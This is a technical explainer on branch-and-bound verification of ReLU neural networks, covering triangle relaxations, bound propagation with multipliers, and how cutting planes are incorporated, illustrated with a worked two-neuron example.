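# Cutting planes and learned conflicts in branch-and-bound verification of ReLU networks

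## Background: splitting ReLU neurons and bounding what remains

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network behaves as specified on every input in some region, whereas testing checks only a sample of those inputs. A typical specification for an image classifier is that changing each pixel by at most a small amount ε never changes the predicted label. A verifier tries either to prove that the specification holds or to find a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates it. A complete verifier always does one or the other if it has enough time, while an incomplete verifier sometimes returns no answer.

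Most complete verifiers for rectified linear unit (ReLU) networks use branch-and-bound. They divide the problem into cases, quickly compute a bound on each, discard the cases the bound settles and divide the rest again. Cuts are extra linear inequalities that tighten the bounds, so fewer cases need dividing. Some cuts come from the geometry of the neurons or from general optimisation software, and others come from cases the search has already settled.

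### The question as the sign of a minimum

A ReLU network alternates linear layers with the function ReLU(v) = max(0, v), applied to each neuron's input v. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) puts every specification in the same form by adding a final layer that outputs a single number, f(x). For the image classifier, f(x) is the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival label. Specifications that join several inequalities with "and" or "or" also fit this form once a few maximum units are added.

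The property holds if f*, the minimum of f over the input region, is at least zero. Any input x in the region with f(x) < 0 is a counterexample. (Bunel and colleagues also count an output of exactly zero as a violation, but this difference does not affect what follows.) Verification requires only the sign of f*, so any nonnegative lower bound on f* proves the property.

One can also pose the question as a search for values of the input and all the neurons that obey the network's equations and make f negative. Every solution of this system is a counterexample, whereas the minimisation ranges over all inputs in the region, including those that are not counterexamples. The two forms give the same answer but allow different cuts.

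A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show most of what follows. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons have inputs a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, and the output is

f = 2.5 − ReLU(a) − ReLU(b).

The true minimum f* is easy to find by hand. If both neurons have positive inputs, their outputs sum to a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If only one has a positive input, the sum is a or b alone, which is also at most 2. So f* = 0.5, which the network attains at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, for example, and the property f ≥ 0 holds. A verifier has to reach this conclusion without checking the cases one by one, because a real network has far too many.

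### Four inequalities and a triangle

A ReLU neuron has two phases. It is active when its output y equals its input v, which requires v ≥ 0, and inactive when y = 0, which requires v ≤ 0. Before the search starts, the verifier computes bounds l ≤ v ≤ u that hold over the whole input region. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive. Either way it is linear over that region. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u. In the example both a and b range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are unstable.

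Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe an unstable neuron exactly with a phase variable z, which is 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and four linear inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ v
- y ≤ u·z
- y ≤ v − l·(1 − z)

If z = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ v. Together with y ≥ v, this gives y = v, and y ≥ 0 then forces v ≥ 0. If z = 0, the line y ≤ u·z becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ v forces v ≤ 0. In each case, the bounds l and u already guarantee the remaining inequality. When v = 0, z can take either value.

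With one z for each unstable neuron, verification becomes a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which a general solver such as Gurobi or CPLEX can work on directly. Tjeng and colleagues did this for networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, which was possible because the bounds l and u showed that a large fraction of those neurons were stable. The difficulty of an instance depends much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the size of the network.

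The integer variables make the program hard to solve. The standard remedy is to let z take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program called the relaxation. The relaxation includes every true behaviour of the network and some impossible ones, so its minimum is at most f*.

One can also remove z from the relaxation altogether. The inequality y ≤ u·z says that z is at least y/u, and y ≤ v − l·(1 − z) says that z is at most (v − l − y)/(−l). A suitable z exists exactly when the first number does not exceed the second, and rearranging that condition gives

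y ≤ u·(v − l)/(u − l).

Together with y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v, this line encloses a triangle in the plane of v and y, with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Researchers call it the triangle relaxation, or the Planet relaxation after the verifier in which Rüdiger Ehlers used it in 2017. The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of one ReLU between l and u. The triangle relaxation has the same minimum as the relaxation with z, but z must stay in the program for cuts that involve phases.

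For the example, l = −2 and u = 2 turn the upper side of the triangle into y_a ≤ a/2 + 1 for the first neuron and y_b ≤ b/2 + 1 for the second, where y_a and y_b are their relaxed outputs. Therefore

f ≥ 2.5 − (a/2 + 1) − (b/2 + 1) = 0.5 − (a + b)/2 = 0.5 − x₁ ≥ −0.5.

The relaxation attains this value, for instance at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. There a = b = 1, and the triangles allow each neuron an output of 1.5, with z_a = z_b = 3/4, although the real outputs are 1. The root bound of −0.5 is negative and the true minimum is positive, so the verifier learns nothing yet. (The looser relaxation in Reluplex, an early verifier, replaces the sloping side of the triangle with y ≤ u, and here it would give 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5.)

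Each triangle is as tight as possible for its own neuron, so the error comes from treating the neurons separately. Each output reaches 1.5 somewhere in the input square, but no input makes the two outputs add up to 3.

### Splitting, bounding and discarding

Branch-and-bound closes the gap by splitting. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first holds only the original problem, the root. It takes one from the list, picks an unstable neuron and creates two children, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. It then computes a lower bound on f in each child. A child whose bound is non-negative contains no counterexample, and the verifier discards it as a verified subproblem. Any other child goes on the list. If the verifier finds a concrete input with f(x) < 0 at any point, perhaps through a quick heuristic attack, it stops and reports that input. If the list becomes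 empty, the property holds.

Splitting helps because once a neuron's phase is known, its output is exactly v or exactly 0, so it needs no triangle. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) proves that in the relaxation, fixing z = 0 is equivalent to requiring v ≤ 0, and fixing z = 1 is equivalent to requiring v ≥ 0. A list of literals can therefore describe a subproblem, with each literal fixing one neuron's phase, such as "a is active".

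In the example, suppose the verifier splits a first. With a inactive, ReLU(a) is 0 and only the second neuron keeps its triangle:

f ≥ 2.5 − 0 − (b/2 + 1) = 1.5 − b/2 ≥ 0.5,

because b is at most 2. This child is verified. With a active, ReLU(a) equals a, and

f ≥ 2.5 − a − (b/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≥ −0.5.

The bound is the same as at the root. The relaxation's minimum now lies at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where b = 0 and the triangle still allows the second neuron an output of 1. Recomputing the bounds on b would not help, since b still ranges from −2 to 2 when a ≥ 0. So the verifier splits b within this child. If b is inactive, f = 2.5 − a ≥ 0.5. If b is active, f = 2.5 − a − b = 2.5 − 2x₁ ≥ 0.5. Both bounds are positive, so no subproblem remains open and the proof is complete.

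| Subproblem | Lower bound | Where the relaxation attains it | True minimum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | −0.5 | x₁ = 1, any x₂ | 0.5 | split a |
| a inactive | 0.5 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | verified |
| a active | −0.5 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | split b |
| a active, b inactive | 0.5 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | verified |
| a active, b active | 0.5 | x₁ = 1, any x₂ | 0.5 | verified |

Many papers label a verified subproblem UNSAT or "infeasible", meaning that it contains no counterexample. The subproblem may still contain many inputs. For example, "a inactive" covers half of the input square. Some combinations of phases are empty because no input produces them, but a verifier can discard a subproblem without knowing whether it is empty.

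The procedure is complete because there are finitely many phases to fix. Once the search has fixed them all, every neuron in the subproblem is linear and the relaxation is exact. Its minimum is then either non-negative or attained at an actual input that violates the property. This argument assumes that the bounding step accounts for the split conditions, which fast bounding methods did not always do.

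The search may still take very long to terminate. With N unstable neurons there are up to 2^N combinations of phases, more than a billion for N = 30. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a benchmark that turns random 3-SAT formulas (lists of conditions on true-or-false variables, with three alternatives in each condition) into ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. Part of each network evaluates the formula, and the rest rejects every input that is not exactly 0 or 1. A violating input then exists if and only if some assignment satisfies the formula, so a fast verifier for all such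 networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Practical instances usually require far fewer subproblems than the worst case, because a good bound lets the verifier discard a subproblem long before all its phases are fixed, but the trees are still large. Zhou and colleagues counted the subproblems that a verifier without cuts visited on the instances it could prove only by branching. The averages ranged from about 900 on one benchmark of large image classifiers to about 64,000 on a much smaller network that adversarial training had made hard to verify.

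A verifier can limit this growth by choosing better neurons to split or by computing better bounds. With better bounds, it can discard a subproblem near the root, which also eliminates all its possible descendants. Verifiers therefore tighten their bounds again after each split, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes. But a tighter bound that takes ten times as long is worth computing only if it eliminates a great many subproblems.

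### Bound propagation and multipliers

Early branch-and-bound verifiers passed each subproblem to a linear programming solver, which finds the exact minimum of the relaxation but is slow on large networks and hard to run on a GPU. Most leading verifiers now use bound propagation, which works backwards through the layers from the network's output and replaces every unstable ReLU with a straight line that keeps the computed lower bound valid. This line is the upper side of the triangle if the ReLU's output has a negative coefficient, and a line through the origin if the coefficient is positive, with a slope between 0 and 1 that the verifier can choose.

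The root bound calculation above was an example of bound propagation. Both outputs enter f with coefficient −1, so we replace them with their upper lines, which leaves 0.5 − a/2 − b/2. Substituting the definitions of a and b gives 0.5 − x₁. The signs of a linear function's coefficients determine where in a box it reaches its minimum, so the bound is easy to compute. The procedure uses only matrix operations, so a GPU can run it on thousands of subproblems at a time.

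In its basic form, the method can make a split neuron linear but cannot use the accompanying condition, such as a ≥ 0, when it bounds the rest of the network. *Closing the Loop* (2026) gives this as the reason a naive split may fail to tighten the bound. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed this limitation in *Beta-CROWN* with non-negative multipliers that give each condition a weight in the lower bound.

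Suppose that in some subproblem with a and b both active, the backward pass has arrived at the expression x₁. Over the input box alone, its minimum is −1. But a and b are non-negative here, so subtracting non-negative amounts of them can only lower the value:

x₁ ≥ x₁ − β_a·a − β_b·b, for any β_a ≥ 0 and β_b ≥ 0.

The right-hand side is again a linear function, and its minimum over the box is a valid lower bound whatever the multipliers are. With both multipliers at 0, the bound is still −1. With both at 1/2, the right-hand side cancels to 0, which is the best possible bound because x₁ = (a + b)/2 cannot be negative when a and b are not. With both at 1, the right-hand side becomes −x₁, and the bound falls back to −1. Since a poor choice of multipliers only loosens the bound and never makes it invalid, the verifier can improve them with a few steps of gradient ascent and stop at any point.

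Multipliers can also show that a subproblem is empty. Two neurons with inputs x₁ − 0.5 and −x₁ − 0.5 can never both be active. If a subproblem requires both to be active and the verifier gives each condition the weight w, the x₁ terms cancel and the lower bound rises by w. Since w can be arbitrarily large, the bound can grow without limit, which shows that no input belongs to the subproblem. Wang and colleagues prove that branch-and-bound with bound propagation is complete when it uses these multipliers. They also show that for fixed l and u, the best multipliers and slopes give the same minimum as a linear programming solver.

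The method of Wang and colleagues was much faster than an older verifier based on linear programming. On a set of 100 properties from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, the older verifier averaged about 1,000 branches and 2,368 seconds per property and ran out of time on 36 per cent. With the same rule for choosing neurons, the newer method averaged about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds and ran out of time on 6 per cent. The older verifier's developers measured its figures on different hardware, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

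Speed alone has not been enough to decide every verification task. The verifier that grew out of this work, α,β-CROWN, now combines bound propagation and branching with cuts, and it placed first in the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues also report its results on six image classifiers trained to make robustness provable. With 1,000 seconds for each task, it left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided, including 14 per cent of those on one network.

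### What a cut may remove

A cut is a linear inequality that the verifier adds to the relaxation in order to remove fractional solutions without changing the answer to the verification question. The example has an obvious candidate. The two outputs never add up to more than 2, so the verifier may add

y_a + y_b ≤ 2.

This inequality excludes the false solution with both outputs at 1.5, and the root bound becomes 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. The property now follows without any splitting, so one inequality replaces four further subproblems. The triangle relaxation of a single neuron cannot express this inequality, because it links two neurons. In a real network, such an inequality is not known in advance, and finding it takes time.

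In integer programming, a valid cut must not remove any valid integer solution. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) state this rule for networks' mixed-integer programs in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. In the minimisation form, the valid integer solutions are the network's true behaviours over the input region, with every phase variable at 0 or 1. The inequality y_a + y_b ≤ 2 meets this rule because every input satisfies it.

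For verification, a cut only needs to keep every counterexample. Once the search has verified the subproblem "a inactive", it may therefore add z_a ≥ 1 and ignore that half of the input square. This cut is not valid in the strict sense, because it removes integer solutions such as the one at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where a = −2, z_a = 0 and f = 2.5. But none of the inputs it removes is a counterexample.

When the property is true, there are no counterexamples to keep, so any inequality would be valid under this rule. The verifier stays sound because it adds an inequality only when it already has a proof that the removed points include no counterexamples. The bound of 0.5 on the subproblem "a inactive" is such a proof.

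The two rules agree if we apply the strict rule to the search for a solution with f < 0 instead of to the minimisation. Every integer solution is then a counterexample, so keeping all integer solutions means keeping all counterexamples. Zhou and colleagues quote the classical definition, but the cuts they derive from verified subproblems satisfy it only when f < 0 is a constraint.

If cuts keep only the counterexamples, a non-negative bound still proves the property, but it may no longer be a lower bound on f*, so it can't be used to measure the margin by which the property holds. If the verifier excluded all three verified leaves of the example, the program would have no solutions and its minimum would count as infinite, while f* would still be 0.5.

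Such cuts also depend on the specification. If we change the constant 2.5 in the example to 1.5, y_a + y_b ≤ 2 remains true because it involves only the hidden neurons, but the exclusion z_a ≥ 1 becomes unsound. At x₁ = 0.8, x₂ = −1, the first neuron is inactive, the second outputs 1.8, and f = −0.3, so the cut would remove a counterexample.

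## How bound propagation takes in arbitrary cuts

A linear programming solver accepts any linear inequality, so adding a cut needs no new theory. Bound propagation, as Wang and colleagues formulated it in 2021, could not handle most cuts. It uses the triangle relaxation, which has already eliminated the phase variables, so it cannot express an inequality such as z_a + z_b ≥ 1. It also works backwards one layer at a time, and each step relates only two adjacent layers, so no single step can include a cut that links a neuron in the first layer to one in the third. The split conditions that Wang and colleagues added, such as a ≥ 0, avoid both problems because each one constrains the input of a single neuron.

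Most cuts that a MILP solver produces pose both difficulties. Zhang and colleagues examined 65,647 such cuts, generated for 39 hard properties. All contained at least one phase variable, and 65,301 involved several layers.

Their method, GCP-CROWN (2022), returns to the relaxation that still contains z and gives every cut a multiplier. It was still part of α,β-CROWN in the 2026 competition, according to Ladner and colleagues, who also list BICCOS, Zhou and colleagues' extension of it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on certifying learned controllers with the verifier, presents both methods as options when standard propagation leaves the bounds too loose. The verifier's open-source library for bound propagation, auto_LiRPA, offers general cutting planes as one of its standard algorithms.

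### A list of cuts in matrix form

Let the network have L linear layers, and let v⁽ⁱ⁾, y⁽ⁱ⁾ and z⁽ⁱ⁾ be the vectors of neuron inputs, neuron outputs and phase variables in layer i. (The papers write x for v and x̂ for y.) Any list of N cuts then has the form

Σᵢ ( H⁽ⁱ⁾v⁽ⁱ⁾ + G⁽ⁱ⁾y⁽ⁱ⁾ + Q⁽ⁱ⁾z⁽ⁱ⁾ ) ≤ d,

where the sum runs over the hidden layers. Each of the N rows is one cut. The matrices H, G and Q hold the coefficients of the inputs, outputs and phases, and d holds the right-hand sides.

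Each inequality so far uses one of the three matrices. The cut y_a + y_b ≤ 2 has two entries of 1 in G and d = 2. The cut z_a ≥ 1, rewritten as −z_a ≤ −1, has a −1 in Q and d = −1. The split condition a ≥ 0, rewritten as −a ≤ 0, has a −1 in H and d = 0. A single cut may also mix all three kinds of variable, from any layers.

### Pricing the constraints

The derivation follows a standard recipe from linear programming. Every constraint of the relaxation receives a multiplier, which acts as a price for violating it:

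| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| v⁽ⁱ⁾ − W⁽ⁱ⁾y⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ − b⁽ⁱ⁾ = 0 | ν⁽ⁱ⁾, of either sign |
| −y ≤ 0 | μ ≥ 0 |
| v − y ≤ 0 | τ ≥ 0 |
| y − u·z ≤ 0 | γ ≥ 0 |
| y − v + l·(1 − z) ≤ 0 | π ≥ 0 |
| the cuts, with d moved to the left | β ≥ 0, one per cut |

The first row is the linear layer, with weights W and biases b. y⁽⁰⁾ is the network's input x. The next four rows are the inequalities for one unstable neuron.

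The Lagrangian is f plus each constraint's left-hand side times its multiplier. At any point that satisfies all the constraints, the equalities contribute zero and the inequalities contribute zero or less, so the Lagrangian is at most f. Enlarging the set of points cannot raise the minimum. We can therefore minimize the Lagrangian subject only to the input box and the limits 0 ≤ z ≤ 1, and still get a lower bound on f.

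With the constraints gone, v and y can take any value, and the minimum is minus infinity unless their total coefficients vanish. For the network's output, this forces ν⁽ᴸ⁾ = −1. For an unstable neuron j in layer i, write W_j for the column of the next layer's weights that multiplies y_j, and H_j, G_j and Q_j for the neuron's columns in the cut matrices. The coefficients of v_j and y_j vanish when

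ν_j = π_j − τ_j − βᵀH_j,

(π_j + γ_j) − (μ_j + τ_j) = ν̂_j, where ν̂_j = ν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀW_j − βᵀG_j.

These equations define a backward pass. Each layer's ν determines ν̂ in the layer before it, and that ν̂ determines the earlier layer's ν. Apart from its sign, ν is the coefficient that ordinary bound propagation carries from layer to layer. The equations also remove the difficulty with distant layers, because a cut's multiplier is a single number known before the pass begins, and each layer adds its own share of the cut when the pass reaches it.

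Stable neurons have simpler rules. An always active neuron has y = v, which merges the two conditions into ν_j = ν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀW_j − βᵀ(H_j + G_j). An always inactive neuron has y = 0, so only ν_j = −βᵀH_j remains.

The phase variable z_j enters the Lagrangian with the coefficient βᵀQ_j − u·γ_j − l·π_j. Since z_j lies between 0 and 1, its best value is 1 if this coefficient is negative and 0 otherwise. Together with the constant l·π_j left over from the last of the four inequalities, the neuron contributes

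h_j = l·π_j − max(0, u·γ_j + l·π_j − βᵀQ_j).

What remains is a linear function of the input, −ν⁽¹⁾ᵀW⁽¹⁾x. If the input region is a box with centre x₀ and radius ε, the minimum of this function has a simple formula, and the complete bound is

g = −ν⁽¹⁾ᵀW⁽¹⁾x₀ − ε·‖ν⁽¹⁾ᵀW⁽¹⁾‖₁ − Σᵢ ν⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀb⁽ⁱ⁾ − βᵀd + Σⱼ h_j,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values.

### Closed forms for the neuron multipliers

Each unstable neuron still has four multipliers of its own. A linear programming solver would optimise all of them together, but GCP-CROWN replaces them with formulas and tunes only β and one slope α per unstable neuron.

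It first assumes that the multipliers on a neuron's upper and lower constraints are never nonzero at the same time. If ν̂_j is positive, then π_j + γ_j = ν̂_j and μ_j = τ_j = 0. If ν̂_j is negative, then μ_j + τ_j = −ν̂_j and π_j = γ_j = 0. The notation [ν̂_j]₊ means max(ν̂_j, 0), and [ν̂_j]₋ means max(−ν̂_j, 0). In the negative case, τ_j = α_j[ν̂_j]₋ for some fraction α_j, which is the adjustable slope of the lower line in ordinary bound propagation.

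It then divides [ν̂_j]₊ between π and γ so as to make h as large as possible. Let C = [ν̂_j]₊ and q = βᵀQ_j. With γ = C − π, the expression inside the maximum becomes uC − q − (u − l)π. While this is positive, h equals uπ − uC + q and rises with π. Once it is negative, h equals lπ and falls, because l is negative. The best π is therefore the one that makes the expression zero:

π* = (u·[ν̂_j]₊ − βᵀQ_j) / (u − l),

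cut off at 0 from below and at [ν̂_j]₊ from above. The corresponding values of h are

- h = l·π*, if lC ≤ q ≤ uC
- h = 0, if q > uC
- h = q, if q < lC

The backward rule for an unstable neuron is then

ν_j = π* − α_j·[ν̂_j]₋ − βᵀH_j.

The ratio π*/C is the slope of the line that replaces the ReLU from above. Without cuts it is u/(u − l), the slope of the triangle's upper side. A cut that favours the active phase, such as −z ≤ −1, makes q negative, which raises the slope towards 1, the slope of an active neuron. A cut that favours the inactive phase lowers it towards 0. Increasing the multiplier of a phase cut therefore gradually turns the relaxed neuron into one with a known phase.

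Evaluating g takes a backward pass and a few extra matrix products, so it runs on a GPU. Automatic differentiation supplies the gradients for α and β. After each step, the verifier sets any negative β to zero and clips α to between 0 and 1. On one group of benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues used 20 steps of the Adam optimiser, with initial step sizes of 0.1 for α and 0.02 for the other multipliers, both shrinking by 2 per cent per step.

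### Two phase cuts in the example

In the two-neuron example, the subproblem "a inactive" has a lower bound of 0.5, and by symmetry so does "b inactive". A verifier that has proved both bounds may add the cuts z_a ≥ 1 and z_b ≥ 1 and return to the root. We give both cuts the same multiplier β.

The pass starts with ν⁽²⁾ = −1. Both outputs have weight −1 in f, so ν̂ = 1 for each neuron. Each neuron has l = −2, u = 2 and βᵀQ_j = −β. Therefore

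π* = (2 + β)/4 and h = −1 − β/2, as long as β ≤ 2.

For larger β, π* stays at 1 and h = −β. Next come the weights of the first layer. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are π* + π* and π* − π*, so the input term is −2π*. The output bias contributes 2.5, and the right-hand sides contribute −βᵀd = 2β. For β ≤ 2 the total is

g = 2.5 − (1 + β/2) − (2 + β) + 2β = −0.5 + β/2.

| β | π* | Input term | Sum of h | −βᵀd | Bound |
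|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −1.5 | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −6 | 6 | 0.5 |

The bound rises from −0.5 to the true minimum of 0.5 and stays there. A multiplier of 1 is enough to prove the property at the root.

If the two multipliers differ, the same calculation gives a bound of −0.5 + min(β_a, β_b, 2)/2. Either cut alone therefore leaves the bound at −0.5, which agrees with the earlier finding that the subproblem "a active" has the same bound as the root. The optimiser has to raise both multipliers together to improve the bound.

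The optimisation may also run out of steps. When the gradient keeps its sign, Adam moves a variable by roughly the step size at each step, so 20 steps on the schedule above would take each multiplier from zero to about 0.33 and the bound to only about −0.33. Multiplying both sides of a cut by ten leaves the relaxation unchanged but gives each step ten times the effect. The scale of a cut therefore affects how much a short optimisation can tighten the bound with it.

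The cut y_a + y_b ≤ 2 behaves differently when its multiplier is too large. The cut enters through G, so ν̂ = 1 − β for both neurons. The bound rises as −0.5 + β until β = 1, where both outputs drop out of the expression and the bound is 0.5. For larger β, the bound is 2.5 − 2β even with the best lower slopes, and it returns to −0.5 at β = 1.5.

### What soundness requires

Every value in these calculations is a valid lower bound, even the loose ones, because with non-negative multipliers the Lagrangian never exceeds f at a point that satisfies the constraints. The formulas for π, γ, μ and τ pick particular non-negative values. As with the split multipliers, the verifier can stop optimising at any point and still have a valid bound.

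This argument assumes that the cuts and the bounds l and u are correct. The method does not check the cuts, so a false one may make the resulting bound too high. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic, so its guarantee does not fully extend to a program that uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that the α,β-CROWN code stores its linear coefficients as floating-point numbers and ignores rounding errors. On networks with planted backdoors, GCP-CROWN wrongly declared 97 images safe and stopped with errors on the remaining 3. The version without cuts also reported 97 per cent robust accuracy, so the cuts did not cause these false results.

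### Why the best multipliers may not be enough

Wang and colleagues proved that, without cuts, the best α and β recover the exact minimum of the relaxation for fixed l and u. GCP-CROWN has no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the closed form for π and γ, which maximises the neuron's own term h but ignores how π also changes ν and, through ν, everything in the earlier layers. They note that a verifier could optimise π and γ as well, but this would add more variables.

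The assumption that a neuron never uses its upper and lower constraints together causes a further loss, which matters particularly for cuts on phases. Take the two neurons a and b again, but suppose that the quantity to bound is simply x₁, and that the relaxation includes z_a ≥ 1 and z_b ≥ 1 as cuts. For the first neuron, the exact relaxation gives

0 ≤ y_a ≤ a + 2·(1 − z_a) ≤ a.

So a is non-negative, and likewise b, which makes the exact minimum 0, as in the earlier example with split multipliers.

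The chain of inequalities uses y_a ≥ 0 as a lower bound and the fourth ReLU inequality as an upper bound, and GCP-CROWN does not allow this combination. Neither y_a nor y_b appears in x₁, so ν̂ = 0 for both neurons, which makes π* = 0 and h = −β. The right-hand side of each cut contributes +β, which cancels h, so the bound is −1 for every choice of multipliers.

Splitting both neurons instead gave 0. A cut on a single phase is therefore weaker in this method than the corresponding split, although the two are equivalent in the exact relaxation. With good multipliers, a verifier that learns z_a ≥ 1 does at least as well by marking the neuron as active everywhere as by adding the cut.

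Bound propagation has one compensating advantage over an exact solver because it can improve l and u, which the solver takes as given. Wang and colleagues compute each of them with another backward pass, and optimise the slopes and multipliers of that pass together with the final bound. Better values of l and u shrink the triangles, so bound propagation can give a tighter bound than the exact minimum of a relaxation built on fixed, looser l and u. Separate slopes and multipliers for every neuron would make the number of variables grow with the square of both the depth and the width of the network, so neurons in the same layer share them.

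### The earlier methods as special cases

If the list of cuts is empty, all the terms with β vanish. For an unstable neuron with positive ν̂, the formulas reduce to π* = u·ν̂/(u − l) and h = l·π*, which are the slope and offset of the triangle's upper side. For negative ν̂, the lower line with slope α remains. The resulting method is CROWN, the basic form of bound propagation, or α-CROWN if the verifier also optimises the slopes.

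β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, appears when the only cuts are the split conditions. Suppose that a subproblem fixes some neuron as active. Its output then equals its input, and the condition −v ≤ 0 puts a −1 in H. The rule for active neurons becomes

ν_j = ν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀW_j + β_j.

For a neuron fixed as inactive, the condition v ≤ 0 puts a +1 in H, and the rule becomes ν_j = −β_j. Wang and colleagues write the same terms with the opposite sign because they track the coefficients of f directly. They observe that an existing CROWN program needs only an extra term after each ReLU layer. GCP-CROWN adds terms in the same place for cuts that contain outputs, phases or several neurons.

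### One list of cuts for every subproblem

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues defines a phase variable for each neuron that is unstable at the root. Branching then fixes some of these variables. In the subproblem "a active", z_a is the constant 1, and the formula for π* no longer applies to that neuron. But a cut such as z_a + z_b ≤ 1 still contains z_a. Zhou and colleagues warn that the original formulas can give incorrect results in this case.

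In the example's subproblem "a active", with the single cut z_a ≥ 1 and multiplier β_a, the right-hand side of the cut adds β_a to the bound. If the program treats neuron a like any other active neuron and omits its phase variable, nothing offsets that contribution. The computed bound is then −0.5 + β_a, which exceeds the true minimum of 0.5 once β_a exceeds 1.

One remedy is to substitute the known phases into the cuts. With z_a = 1, the cut z_a + z_b ≤ 1 becomes z_b ≤ 0. But each subproblem has fixed different neurons, so each would need its own rewritten list, and a GPU may be processing thousands of subproblems at once. Zhou and colleagues leave the cuts alone and change the backward pass. Their rules for each kind of neuron are as follows, with r_j short for ν⁽ⁱ⁺¹⁾ᵀW_j:

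| Neuron j in the subproblem | ν_j | h_j |
|---|---|---|
| always active | r_j − βᵀ(H_j + G_j) | none |
| always inactive | −βᵀH_j | none |
| fixed as active | r_j − βᵀ(H_j + G_j) + μ_j | βᵀQ_j |
| fixed as inactive | −βᵀH_j − τ_j | 0 |
| unstable and not yet split | π* − α_j·[ν̂_j]₋ − βᵀH_j | as in the closed form |

The last column accounts for the constants. A neuron fixed as active has z_j = 1, so its cut term βᵀQ_j·z_j equals βᵀQ_j. For a neuron fixed as inactive, the term is zero. The result is the same as substituting the fixed phases into the cuts. For z_a + z_b ≤ 1 with a active, the right-hand side contributes −β and the fixed phase contributes +β. These sum to zero, which is the constant for z_b ≤ 0.

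The multipliers μ_j and τ_j come from the original list of constraints. When z_j = 1 and y_j = v_j, the inequality y_j ≥ 0 becomes v_j ≥ 0 and keeps its multiplier μ_j. When z_j = 0 and y_j = 0, the inequality y_j ≥ v_j becomes v_j ≤ 0 and keeps its multiplier τ_j. The neuron's other constraints become redundant. Without cuts, only these two multipliers remain, and they are the split multipliers of β-CROWN.

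With these rules the subproblem "a active" can use the full list, z_a ≥ 1 and z_b ≥ 1. The first cut already holds there, and its two contributions, −β_a from the fixed phase and +β_a from the right-hand side, cancel. The bound is

g = −0.5 + β_b/2 − 2μ_a, for β_b ≤ 2.

The best choice is μ_a = 0 and β_b = 2, which gives 0.5, so the second cut verifies the subproblem without a split on b.

In the subproblem "a inactive", z_a is fixed at 0, which violates the cut z_a ≥ 1. The cut's right-hand side still contributes +β_a, but the z_a term contributes nothing. With the remaining split and cut multipliers at zero, the bound is 0.5 + β_a, which grows without limit as β_a increases. This is correct because the cut excludes the subproblem. The verifier needs no separate test for this conflict, because the same backward pass and list of cuts handle both subproblems.

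## Cuts from neuron geometry and from MILP solvers

Even when bound propagation accepts any list of cuts, a verifier still needs to find good ones, and better multipliers cannot replace them. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares convex relaxations that treat a network layer by layer, and proves that the primal and dual versions cannot exceed the same lower bound. For a ReLU network, this barrier is the minimum of the triangle relaxation, which is −0.5 in the two-neuron example. To get past it, a verifier must either split neurons or add constraints that relate quantities that the triangle relaxation treats separately.

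### A neuron and its individual inputs

The triangle relates a neuron's output y only to its total input v, not to the individual inputs that make up v. In the example, a = x₁ + x₂ equals 1 at both (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), so the triangle allows y_a = 1.5 at both points. Any convex relaxation has to allow 1.5 at (0.5, 0.5), because this point lies three quarters of the way from (−1, −1), where the output is 0, to (1, 1), where it is 2. At (1, 0), however, a convex relaxation needs to allow values only up to 1, because this point lies on the edge of the input square, halfway between (1, −1), where the output is 0, and (1, 1), where it is 2.

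Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, worked out all the inequalities that the individual inputs make available. Let v = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, where each input lies in a known interval. Write pᵢ for the smallest value of wᵢxᵢ on its interval and qᵢ for the largest. Then, for every subset I of the inputs,

y ≤ Σ_{i in I} (wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ·(1 − z)) + Σ_{i not in I} qᵢ·z + b·z.

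Both phases satisfy this inequality. If the neuron is active, then z = 1 and the right-hand side is v with some of the terms wᵢxᵢ replaced by their largest values, so it is at least v, which equals y. If the neuron is inactive, then z = 0 and y = 0, and the right-hand side is a sum of nonnegative differences wᵢxᵢ − pᵢ, so it is at least y.

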